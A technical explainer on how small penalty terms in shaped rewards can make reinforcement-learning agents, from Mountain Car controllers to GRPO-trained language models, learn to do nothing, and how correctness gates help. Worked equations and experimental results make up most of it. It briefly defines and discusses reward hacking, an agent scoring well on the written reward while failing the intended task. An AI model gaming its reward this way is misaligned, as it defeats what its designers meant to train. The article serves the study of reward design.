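# Penalty terms in shaped rewards: how they can collapse sparse-reward training, and what correctness gates do about it

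## Rewards, penalties and sparse success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. A designer writes the rule that computes the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more. Engineers train robot controllers this way, and AI companies use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and the use of tools. The simplest reward gives credit only for success. Designers usually add small penalties for waste, because they also want the robot to save energy or the model to keep its answers short. While success is still rare, those penalties can make up most of what the agent learns from, and it may learn to do nothing.

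Mountain car, a standard test problem, is one of the simplest examples. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak for a direct climb, so it has to back up the opposite hill first and gain speed on the way down. In the version described in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation, the reward is 100 points for reaching the flag, minus 0.1 × a² at every step, where a is the force the engine applies (between −1 and 1). Each attempt, or episode, lasts at most 999 steps. An untrained car moves back and forth, accumulating penalties, and seldom gets near the flag, while a car with its engine off receives no penalty. The page for an older release, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that does not reach the flag soon enough will learn that it does better not to move, and will then never find the flag. *GEP-PG* (Colas,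 Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) calls the reward deceptive because, before the first success, it may drive the car towards ever smaller accelerations. Legged robots also end up standing still when the penalty on joint torque and speed is high, according to *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019).

### States, policies and returns

At each step the agent observes a state (for the car, its position and velocity) and chooses an action (a force). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or more often into probabilities of actions. In current systems it is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counted at a discount:

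G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its full value. Discounting can change which policy is best. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, rewarded a legged robot for being near a target at the end of a six-second episode and penalized it for torque and other strain throughout. Because discounting gave later penalties less weight than earlier ones, the robot learned to wait and then sprint at the last moment. The designers had to add another penalty for idling far from the target.

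Language models fit the same scheme. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. When a program checks only the final answer, the model receives its whole reward at the end of the text.

### The policy gradient

Many training algorithms follow the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ so as to raise the expected return J:

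∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took in state sₜ, Gₜ is the return from step t onward, and b(sₜ) is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return from that state. (With discounting, the exact gradient has an extra factor γᵗ, which most implementations drop.) The term ∇log π points towards parameters that make the action more probable. The difference in brackets is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the baseline. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Algorithms can't compute the expectation E exactly in a large problem, so they average over a batch of episodes collected with the current policy.

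The update makes whatever did better than average more likely. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, because probabilities sum to one and a push common to every action cancels out. The comparison is always with the policy's own recent behaviour. In a batch where every episode failed, some failures still beat the average and become more likely, while a flag that no episode reached contributes nothing to the sum.

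### What designers add to a reward

A **sparse reward** is zero unless the policy succeeds, which an untrained policy rarely does. One example is a reward of 1 when a language model's final answer matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. The reward for Rudin and colleagues' robot is very nearly sparse. It is zero for the first five seconds, and during the final second it is larger the closer the robot is to the target.

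A **shaped reward** is the task reward plus extra terms meant to guide learning. Rudin and colleagues gave their robot a bonus for moving toward the target, and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. For a language model, the extra term might be partial credit for each valid step of a proof.

A **penalty term** is an extra term that subtracts from the reward, either for something other than failing the task or for failing it in a particular way. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) reward a four-legged robot for moving at the commanded velocity and subtract penalties for foot slip, power loss, jerky motion and several other things. With language models, designers penalize the use of tokens or tool calls, or give a wrong answer a lower score than an admission of ignorance.

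A **correctness gate** applies an extra term only when the agent has solved the task, or solves it often enough. A gated energy penalty would apply only to episodes where the robot reached its target. A gated length penalty would apply only to correct answers, so a wrong answer would score the same whatever its length.

A **base reward** is a fixed positive amount given for meeting a minimal condition. A robot might earn it for each step it stays upright, and a language model might earn it for putting its answer in a format the checker can read.

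### Scoring answers against one another

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization, for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the model itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced that network with a simple comparison and named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of answers from the current model (64 of them in that work), scores each one, and computes

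Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token in answer i receives the same advantage Aᵢ.

If one answer in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are wrong, they form an **all-fail group**, a set of sampled answers to one prompt, none of which is correct. Every reward then equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The update depends on the spread of rewards inside the group, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about rewards that give most answers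 the same score. Under a purely sparse reward, then, an all-fail group has no effect on the model beyond a lost chance to learn. With a length penalty, wrong answers of different lengths get different scores, so the model gets an update based on length rather than correctness.

### Wrong optimum or learning trap

**Collapse** is a lasting fall in task success as the policy narrows to a useless behaviour that incurs little penalty. **Reward hacking** means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted it to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly defines it as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The motionless car fits neither definition of reward hacking, because it scores 0 on a problem that Gym counts as solved above 90.

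Either of two failures can leave a machine idle. In a **wrong optimum**, the policy that scores highest on the shaped reward does not do the task, so even a perfect algorithm will produce that policy. In a **learning trap**, the highest-scoring policy does the task, but training moves the starting policy away from it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. If the written reward of a useless output exceeds that of the best output, maximising the reward can lead to reward hacking. If it falls below the best output's reward but exceeds the starting policy's average, policy-gradient training can still stall near the useless output. The car fits the stalling case. Keeping the engine off scores 0, which is less than the 90-plus for a good climb but more than the car's below-zero average while it almost never reaches the flag. The paper shows that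 progress can slow down, but not that the policy never recovers.

The formal definition of a "hackable" reward is too broad to separate the two failures. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts it, a reward is hackable if at least one policy earns a strictly higher expected return than another but is strictly worse at the true objective. The car's reward meets this definition. A car that burns 50 points of fuel per attempt and reaches the flag once in a hundred attempts is better at reaching flags than an idle car, but its expected return is −49, which is lower than the idle car's. Yet the best policy under this reward climbs the hill. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, so the label gives little guidance on what to fix.

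A more useful check is to compare the shaped return of a policy the designer knows to be good with that of the degenerate one. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and explains it with a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. If the learned controller lands worse than a human pilot, the designer scores both flights with the written reward. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm is at fault. Otherwise, the reward is at fault. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator first, since it is probably faulty if the controller flies well in simulation and badly in reality.

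Leaving the engine off scores 0, and a policy that meets Gym's standard scores over 90, so if the car idles, the reward is sound and the learning has failed. Full force for all 999 steps loses 99.9 points, so even the most wasteful climb within the time limit scores a tenth of a point more than idling. If the energy penalty were more than ten times larger, a climb that used to score 90 would lose over 100 points to it instead of 10, and idling would score higher. The car could sit in the valley in either case, so watching it would not show whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

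That sum ignores discounting, and the test should use the same discount as training. At γ = 0.99 and the original energy penalty, a car at full force scores below zero if it needs more than about 240 steps to reach the flag. The test also compares only two policies. If the good policy scores higher, that proves idling is not optimal, but some other useless behaviour might score higher still. When the idle policy scores higher, the reward is proven to misrank the pair, though a climb that uses less energy might beat both.

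In a small enough problem, the designer can avoid these doubts by computing the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a classroom tool, includes an environment where the user can set a positive reward for falling into a pit. At +20, the best policy heads for the nearest pit, which is a wrong optimum. At +5, below the break-even value of 7.774, the pit is no longer the best choice, but an under-trained agent still goes there. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the +5 case was at first mistaken for reward hacking.

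The test is harder to apply to language models, because the good policy has to be one the model could learn. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each token subtracts 0.0001, and a serious attempt takes 2,000 tokens. A policy that always succeeds earns 0.8, while an immediate, worthless answer earns roughly zero. A policy that succeeds one time in ten averages −0.1. The break-even success rate is 20%, so the result depends on whether the model can exceed 20% on these prompts. That is often unknown before training, even when a textbook provides a reference solution.

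Neither failure is visible in the total reward alone, which may rise steadily while the agent gives up on the task. PyTorch's *Debugging RL* suggests checking whether the agent favours a single component of the reward, such as small actions over speed. That can catch a collapse early, but the curves may look the same whether the cause is the reward or the learning. A wrong optimum needs a different reward, because better exploration or longer training will still lead to the bad policy. Potential-based shaping can't fix a wrong optimum, because the term it adds leaves the best policies unchanged. With a learning trap, the designer can keep the reward's final form and change how training gets there, for instance by delaying the penalties until the agent has begun to succeed.

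## How a penalty outweighs a rare reward

A policy with only two adjustable numbers is enough to show how a learning trap works. In each episode the policy either attempts the task, with probability p, or does nothing and scores 0. An attempt costs c however it ends. With probability q it succeeds and earns R. The expected reward is

J = p(qR − c)

Both p and q have to stay between 0 and 1, so training adjusts them through two logistic parameters, u and v, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The policy gradient then has one component for attempting and one for skill:

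∂J/∂u = p(1 − p)(qR − c)

∂J/∂v = p · q(1 − q) · R

The component for attempting has the same sign as qR − c. While q is below c/R, an attempt lowers the return on average, so training makes attempts rarer. The component for skill is always positive, but it is proportional to p because the policy improves only in episodes where it attempts the task. So q must rise above c/R before attempts become too rare for the policy to keep improving.

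Suppose the reward for success is R = 1, the penalty for each attempt is c = 0.05, the policy attempts the task with probability p = 0.5, and an attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.01. The gradient on attempting is 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −0.01, and the gradient on skill is 0.5 × 0.0099, or about +0.005. The penalty is only a twentieth of the reward, yet the gradient against attempting is about twice as large as the gradient towards skill. A policy that always attempts the task and always succeeds would get 0.95, so this is a learning trap, provided that training can raise q above the break-even value of 0.05.

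### How far attempts fall

With exact gradients and small steps, the path of training has a closed form. Dividing one component by the other removes time from the equations, and integrating shows that the quantity

u + eᵘ − (1 − 2k)v − (1 − k)eᵛ − k e⁻ᵛ, where k = c/R,

stays constant throughout. The attempt rate reaches its lowest point when q = c/R, and the formula gives its value there. The table shows it for runs that start at p = 0.5 with a cost of 0.05 and a reward of 1.

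| Starting success rate q | Lowest attempt rate p |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The drop is steep because the last term of the formula, k e⁻ᵛ, is close to c/(qR) when q is small, and the lowest attempt rate shrinks roughly exponentially as that ratio grows. The penalty's effect therefore depends on its size relative to the average reward an attempt currently brings. Cutting the penalty tenfold, to 0.005, would raise the last figure in the table to 0.17.

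The example with a gradient of −0.01 on attempting does recover, but the penalty slows it down. At a learning rate of 1, a run that starts at q = 0.01 needs about 320 updates to reach the break-even success rate, compared with about 150 without the penalty. A run that starts at q = 0.001 would also recover in principle, but only after more than 10²⁰ updates.

Real training does worse because it estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, one episode in 200 succeeds on average. About 73% of batches of 64 episodes contain no success, so every attempt in them scores −0.05 and every idle episode scores 0. With one success among some 32 attempts, attempts still average less than 0, because the success adds 1 point and the penalties subtract 1.6. Attempts average more than idle episodes only when a batch contains at least two successes, which happens about 4% of the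 time. Once p has fallen to 0.003, most batches contain no attempts. In those batches, every episode scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

Raising q before applying the penalty, or using a smaller penalty while q is low, would avoid the fall. A correctness gate that penalized only successful attempts would also avoid it, because the expected reward would become pq(R − c) and the gradient on attempting would be positive for any q above zero.

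### Why a stalled policy recovers slowly

The model uses separate parameters for attempting and for skill, and it has only one task to learn. Two lines of theory describe similar stalls in training without that simplification, though neither directly studies a penalty on attempts.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a problem in which a policy sees one of several contexts and earns 1 for the action that matches it. When the policy learns from its own choices, the gradient on its success rate x is proportional to x(1 − x). If a teacher supplied the right action every time, the factor would be 1 − x. At a success rate of 1%, the two factors are 0.0099 and 0.99, a hundredfold difference. The extra x appears for the same reason as the p in the skill gradient, because a policy that rarely chooses the right action produces little data from which to learn it.

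Schaul and colleagues add a second factor, interference. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so an update that improves one can make another worse. In their example with two contexts and two actions, the cosine between the two contexts' gradients is −1/2 everywhere, so the contexts always compete. Whichever starts ahead tends to improve first, while the other stalls or declines. By the time the network has learned the first context, it may succeed so rarely in the second that training goes through a long plateau. In simulations that began at low performance, the rate of progress fell to 10⁻⁵ or less at some point in about 20% of runs. With eight contexts, each plateau took exponentially longer to cross than the one before.

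Schaul and colleagues had no penalties in their problem, so applying their result to penalties is an extension. An untrained policy can reduce an energy penalty immediately by doing less, so early training will probably improve that part of the objective at the expense of the task. In their problem, the plateaus disappeared when each context had its own network, and also when the policy chose its training actions uniformly at random, so that its current success no longer determined its training data.

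The attempt model also matches the stalling case in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, with idling as the mediocre output that beats the policy's current average. Success earns 0.95, idling earns 0 and failure earns −0.05, while the starting policy averages −0.02. A softmax policy turns a numerical score for each output into a probability. If the outputs share no features, each output's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Idling has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.02, so its score rises at a rate of 0.01. Success has a far larger advantage, 0.97, but a probability of only 0.005, so its score rises at a rate of about 0.005.

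If success is rare enough at the start, its probability keeps falling until the policy puts almost all its weight on the mediocre output, where the gradient nearly vanishes. Escaping then provably takes time at least on the order of π^(−14/13), where π is the starting probability of the best output. If the mediocre output had the lowest possible reward instead, training would take at most on the order of π⁻¹. The difference between these times grows without limit as π shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/π, so the theorem establishes a delay without showing that typical delays are severe. The theorem also assumes that outputs share no features. When the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features, so that raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, the policy may never reach the best output.

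A language-model experiment in the same work shows this attraction. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on prompts that each carried two formatting or wording constraints. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and another gave 1 point only when the answer satisfied both. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In another case, the half-point reward taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities can signal a risk but don't reliably predict the outcome. The half-correct answer drew the model away from the full solution in this experiment, and idling can do the same whenever attempts lose points on average.

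### The car that learns not to move

In Continuous Mountain Car, a car in a valley earns 100 points for reaching the flag and loses 0.1a² points at each step, where a is the force the policy applies. The policy can reduce this penalty gradually, because it sets a force at every step instead of choosing once between trying and idling. If the forces are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the average of a² is 1/3, so a 999-step episode that never reaches the flag loses 0.1 × 999/3, or about 33 points. Halving every force reduces the loss to about 8 points, and applying no force reduces it to 0, so each change raises the return immediately.

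In Gymnasium's published equations of motion, the engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. So to reach the flag, the engine has to push in one direction for many steps, then in the other for many steps, in time with the car's swing. Independent random forces mostly cancel out.

In the attempt model, a failed episode with random forces loses 33 points. If the penalty in a successful episode is no larger, the share of episodes that must reach the flag for trying to break even is between a quarter and a third. A good climb scores over 90 points, so the obstacle is the low success rate early in training.

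Colas and colleagues measured how often Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm, gets past this stage. DDPG trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the return from applying a given force in a given state, and the actor chooses the force. Training shifts the actor toward forces with higher estimated returns. Before the first success, the critic learns only from energy penalties, so it estimates higher returns for gentler forces, and the actor shifts toward them.

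Each variant had 1,000 trials, and a trial ended if it had not reached the flag after 50,000 steps. DDPG reached the flag in 22% of trials with random noise added to the forces, and in 42% with the noise added to the network's parameters instead. In a sample of 20 runs with noise on the forces, most never found the flag, and performance was unstable in those that did. A version with no exploration noise also did badly, while noise that started strong and faded did better than constant noise. Strong noise at the start makes the agent more likely to reach the flag before the actor has learned to save energy.

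Their alternative, a goal exploration process, does not use the reward while it searches. It first runs a handful of random policies and records how far the car ranges, the highest position it reaches and the energy it spends under each one. Then it repeatedly picks a random outcome as a target, finds the stored policy that came closest to it, and perturbs that policy's parameters. The process found the flag in all 1,000 trials, after an average of 3,875 steps with a simple linear policy and 3,773 with a neural network of the same shape as DDPG's actor. That is about four full-length episodes, so it typically succeeded while it was still trying random policies. A learner that used the reward usually failed, even with more than ten times as many steps.

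The methods compared differ in how they explore as well as how they use the reward, so the energy penalty may not explain the whole gap. A random policy applies the same rule throughout an episode, so it is more likely to produce long coordinated pushes than noise added to individual forces. DDPG with parameter noise shares some of that advantage but still failed in 58% of trials.

Earlier results on the same reward were much better. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016), in *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, described standing still as a strong local optimum but found that DDPG learned to escape it. They averaged results over 10 runs and used an actor with just 51 parameters. They compared DDPG with the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), which samples a population of parameter settings around the current one, runs each on the task and moves towards those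 that score best. CMA-ES also learned the task, but it needed more interactions with the environment and varied more from run to run. Its best single result was slightly better than DDPG's, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant.

The same algorithm and reward mostly succeeded in one study and mostly failed in another. The 2016 actor was far smaller and had a learning rate 100 times higher than the later one, and the training memory permanently kept its first 20,000 samples, which would preserve any early success. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered. One would expect this sensitivity in a learning trap, where the outcome depends on whether a success arrives early enough and what the algorithm does with it.

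Colas and colleagues also tested Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that receives a task reward at every step. Its reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of its action. The penalty has the same form and coefficient as the car's, but even a clumsy step forward earns something. Across 20 runs, DDPG finished with an average return of 3,596 with noise on actions and 4,961 with noise on parameters, while goal exploration alone reached 2,105, reversing the ranking from the car task. The car and the runner differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of sparsity, but it shows that a penalty on effort need not stop DDPG from learning to move.

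The valley alone doesn't prevent learning either. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) used a version of the problem with three possible actions and no energy penalty. It trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With a reward of 1 at the flag and 0 elsewhere, the DQN reliably found the flag in the standard valley. The DDPG experiments used a different algorithm and different actions, but this result makes it harder to blame their failures on the shape of the valley.

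### When the penalty is for failing

Designers also subtract points from every failed episode. This differs from a penalty for trying, because an agent that cannot opt out can avoid the failure penalty only by succeeding. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of such a penalty in *The RL Perceptron*, using a model simple enough to solve.

The agent, called the student, makes T two-way decisions per episode. It is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, and chooses according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A second perceptron, the teacher, defines the correct decisions. The student receives a reward of r if all T decisions are right and a penalty of s otherwise. With T = 13, random guessing succeeds on average once in 8,192 episodes. Without a penalty, the student's performance plateaus until successes start to arrive, and the plateau gets longer as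 T grows. With a penalty, the student also learns from failed episodes, so it leaves the plateau sooner.

A large penalty has the opposite effect in the long run. The researchers derived equations for the overlap ρ between student and teacher, which is 0 for a random student and 1 for a perfect one. For a student whose weights keep a fixed length, those equations combine to

dρ/dα = (r + s)(1 − ρ²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − (ρ/2T)[(r² − s²)P^T + s²]

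Here α is training time and P is the chance of getting a single decision right. The positive part is the pull towards the teacher, which is proportional to r + s. The rest is the erosion caused by random jitter in the updates. When nearly every episode fails, that erosion is about ρs²/2T, so it grows with the square of the penalty s. The penalty therefore adds more pull than erosion only while it is small.

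With T = 13 and r = 1, a penalty of 0.1 lets the student settle at an overlap of about 0.96, where it gets 91% of individual decisions right. With a penalty of 1, the only resting point is at an overlap of about 0.005, where it gets 50.2% right, barely better than chance. A range of penalties between these values has both a good and a bad resting point, and Patel and colleagues found that a randomly initialised student ends up at the bad one with high probability. Just below that range, the student still reaches the good point but learns much more slowly, so the penalty no longer provides the speed advantage that justified it. The range with two resting points is much smaller with T = 8.

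The student in this model cannot idle, so it fails through a kind of confusion rather than by retreating from the task. The update also subtracts no baseline. While almost all episodes fail, an accurate baseline would give a failed episode an advantage near zero and remove most of the jitter from the penalty. The test on the video game Bossfight used no penalty, so the evidence for extra resting points comes from the model's equations and simulations. Despite these limits, the model shows that a penalty can speed up early learning and still worsen the final result, even when the agent can avoid it only by doing the task.

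### When a penalty on every step helps

A penalty can also make an impractically slow search manageable. The clearest results concern Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking each action a in each state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

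If every estimate starts at zero and only the goal gives a reward, each update replaces a zero with a zero until the agent reaches the goal. All actions look equally good, so the agent wanders at random, and on some maps the time it needs to find the goal grows exponentially with the number of states. If each action also carries a penalty of 1 point, the estimate for an action drops to −1 once the agent has tried it. Untried actions stay at 0, so when the agent returns to a state, it picks an action it hasn't tried there.

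Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that either this change in the reward or a change in the starting estimates is enough to make such problems tractable. Their *Exploration with and without a Map* shows that on a map with n states, Q-learning with starting estimates of zero and a penalty of 1 per action reaches the goal in at most the order of n³ steps. No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the map can improve on that order in the worst case. The proofs assume that actions have fixed outcomes and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover problems with irreversible mistakes.

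*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) repeated the comparison on a line of 60 states with the goal at the far end. A penalty on each step, with or without a reward at the goal, led to faster learning than the goal reward alone. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. This roughly twentyfold increase made the best action easier to distinguish.

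A step penalty affects exploration through its relation to the agent's initial value estimates. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, identify a threshold of r/(1 − γ), the return from collecting the ordinary step reward r forever. If the estimates start above the threshold, an action's estimate falls when the agent tries it, so the agent explores systematically. If they start at the threshold, the agent wanders at random. If they start below it, familiar actions look better than new ones, so the agent keeps repeating them. With a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −100, far below initial estimates of zero. With no step cost, the threshold is zero, the same as those estimates.

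A designer can therefore get the same effect without any penalty by starting the estimates higher. Averaging over 50 runs in a 20-by-20 maze, Matignon and colleagues found that the agent reached the goal faster in the first trials when its estimates started above the threshold. Later, however, it kept exploring and took longer routes than necessary. They did not plot the runs that started below the threshold, because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

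The benefit seems to extend to neural networks. Zhou and colleagues also trained their DQN in a harder valley, whose left side continued into a deep trap. With a reward only at the flag, the car often got lost there, and returning it to the start at random moments sped up learning. With a cost of 1 per step instead, finding the flag was no longer the main difficulty, so these resets made little difference, and the most frequent ones did slight harm. The researchers ran 2,048 trials for each reset rate, but they tuned the learning rate and exploration schedule separately for each reward.

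A step cost and an energy charge both subtract points before the first success, but they fall on different behaviour. In the attempt model, suppose that idling costs c as well. The expected reward becomes

J = pqR − c

The gradient on attempting is now p(1 − p)qR, which is +0.0025 with the earlier numbers instead of −0.01. The penalty drops out because it now applies whether the policy attempts or idles. Idling scores −0.05, the same as failure and slightly less than the new average of −0.045, so training no longer shifts probability toward it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* applies the same remedy by giving the mediocre output a low reward so that the policy doesn't settle on it. In a policy-gradient method with a baseline, the shared penalty cancels out. It removes the incentive to idle but doesn't produce the systematic search that it produces in Q-learning.

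Even with optimistic starting estimates of 0, a Q-learner can still learn to idle under the car's energy penalty. In a simplified valley with finitely many states, the estimate for each force falls below 0 once the agent tries it, just as every action's estimate does under a step penalty. But idling earns exactly 0 and leads to another state where idling is worth 0, so its estimate never falls. A greedy agent therefore tries each force at most once per state and, unless it happens to find the flag along the way, settles on idling.

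A penalty discourages an agent from attempting a task only if the agent can reduce the penalty by not trying. In Mountain Car with a penalty of 1 per step, it can't, because an idle car receives the same penalty as a moving one and only reaching the flag ends the episode early. If the agent could also end the episode by quitting, trying would incur step penalties that quitting avoids.

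## How group-normalised training enlarges small penalties

Making the penalty smaller can limit the damage in the attempt model, but not in an all-fail group under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and a smaller penalty shrinks that standard deviation by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

If four wrong answers to one prompt are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, and the penalty is 0.001 points per 1,000 tokens, their rewards are −0.001, −0.002, −0.003 and −0.004. The mean is −0.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00112, so the advantages run from +1.34 for the shortest answer to −1.34 for the longest. A penalty 1,000 times larger would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean would grow by the same factor.

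| Four answers, 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | Advantages, shortest answer first |
|---|---|
| All wrong, no penalty | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, 0.001 per 1,000 tokens | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All wrong, 1 per 1,000 tokens | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Longest correct, no penalty | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Longest correct, 0.001 per 1,000 tokens | −0.575, −0.577, −0.580, +1.732 |

In a group where every answer is wrong, the shortest answer gets more than three-quarters of the advantage that a correct answer gets in a group with one success. The same length penalty hardly matters when the group contains a success. An extra 1,000 tokens then changes a wrong answer's advantage by about 0.002, compared with 0.89 in the all-fail group, a ratio of nearly 400.

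If the rewards in a group differ, the squared advantages add up to the number of answers. By this measure, a group with no correct answers and a tiny length penalty gives as strong a training signal as a group with a correct answer, and that signal concerns only length. Such groups are common while success is rare. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. The share falls to 44% at a 5% chance and 2.8% at a 20% chance.

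Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so a small enough penalty does become harmless. The threshold depends on the size of that constant. With a constant of 0.0001, the shortest answer's advantage falls only from 1.34 to 1.23 at the original penalty, but it falls to about 0.015 at a penalty 1,000 times smaller.

### Where the spread in a group comes from

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the reward as an outcome O plus a weight w times an extra term Φ, and split the variance within a group into its parts:

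Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w²Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ)

When every answer fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. The standard deviation is then |w| times the standard deviation of Φ. Dividing by it cancels the magnitude of w and leaves only its sign.

Li and Shi see this as an opportunity because the extra term lets a model learn from groups that would otherwise have no effect. They want to teach agents rules that success alone doesn't reflect, such as not phoning people outside business hours, and a penalty for breaking such a rule can usefully distinguish failed attempts. They also warn that the model may learn to do nothing if the penalty becomes its main signal. A length penalty carries less information about the task, because the shortest of four wrong answers isn't necessarily closer to the right one.

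Their method normalises the outcome and the penalty separately before combining them. If the designer weights the penalty after normalising it, the weight keeps its effect even in a group where every attempt fails, because no later division cancels it.

The same enlargement occurs when every answer in a group is correct. Var(O) is again zero, so a small bonus for brevity determines every advantage. A correctness gate therefore stops the enlargement in all-fail groups but not in all-correct ones.

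Because GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, it also doesn't exactly maximise the reward the designer wrote. It gives more weight to prompts whose answers get similar scores. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 points per 8,192 tokens, so that cutting 1,000 tokens saves 0.037 points. Half the prompts are easy. The model always solves them, and the lengths of its answers have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. It solves the other half 50% of the time, and cutting 1,000 tokens from those answers would lower the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

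If the model shortened all its answers, it would gain 0.037 on the easy prompts and lose 0.163 on the harder ones, so the average reward would fall. GRPO divides the gain by about 0.037 and the loss by about 0.5, which makes the gain 1.0 and the loss 0.33. The update therefore favours shorter answers.

### Length penalties on a small reasoning model

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16, and changed only the reward. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, using an average of 5,553 tokens.

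Their main comparison used this reward, plus a point for correct formatting:

r = c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ/L) − β(1 − c)(1 − ℓ/L)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the limit of 8,192. The middle term is a bonus for short correct answers. The last term applies only to wrong answers, and β sets its weight. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens.

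| β | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one run) | 88.6% / 4,678 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| 0 (another run) | 87.8% / 2,778 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 67.8% / 970 | 55.8% / 984 | 59.6% / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.4% / 881 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 62.8% / 832 | 56.0% / 594 | 61.8% / 991 |
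| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 87.6% / 2,912 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 67.8% / 1,392 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with β above zero collapsed, even at 0.01, which is a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus. Of the two runs with β at zero, which differed only in their random seed, one collapsed by step 800 and the other did not collapse.

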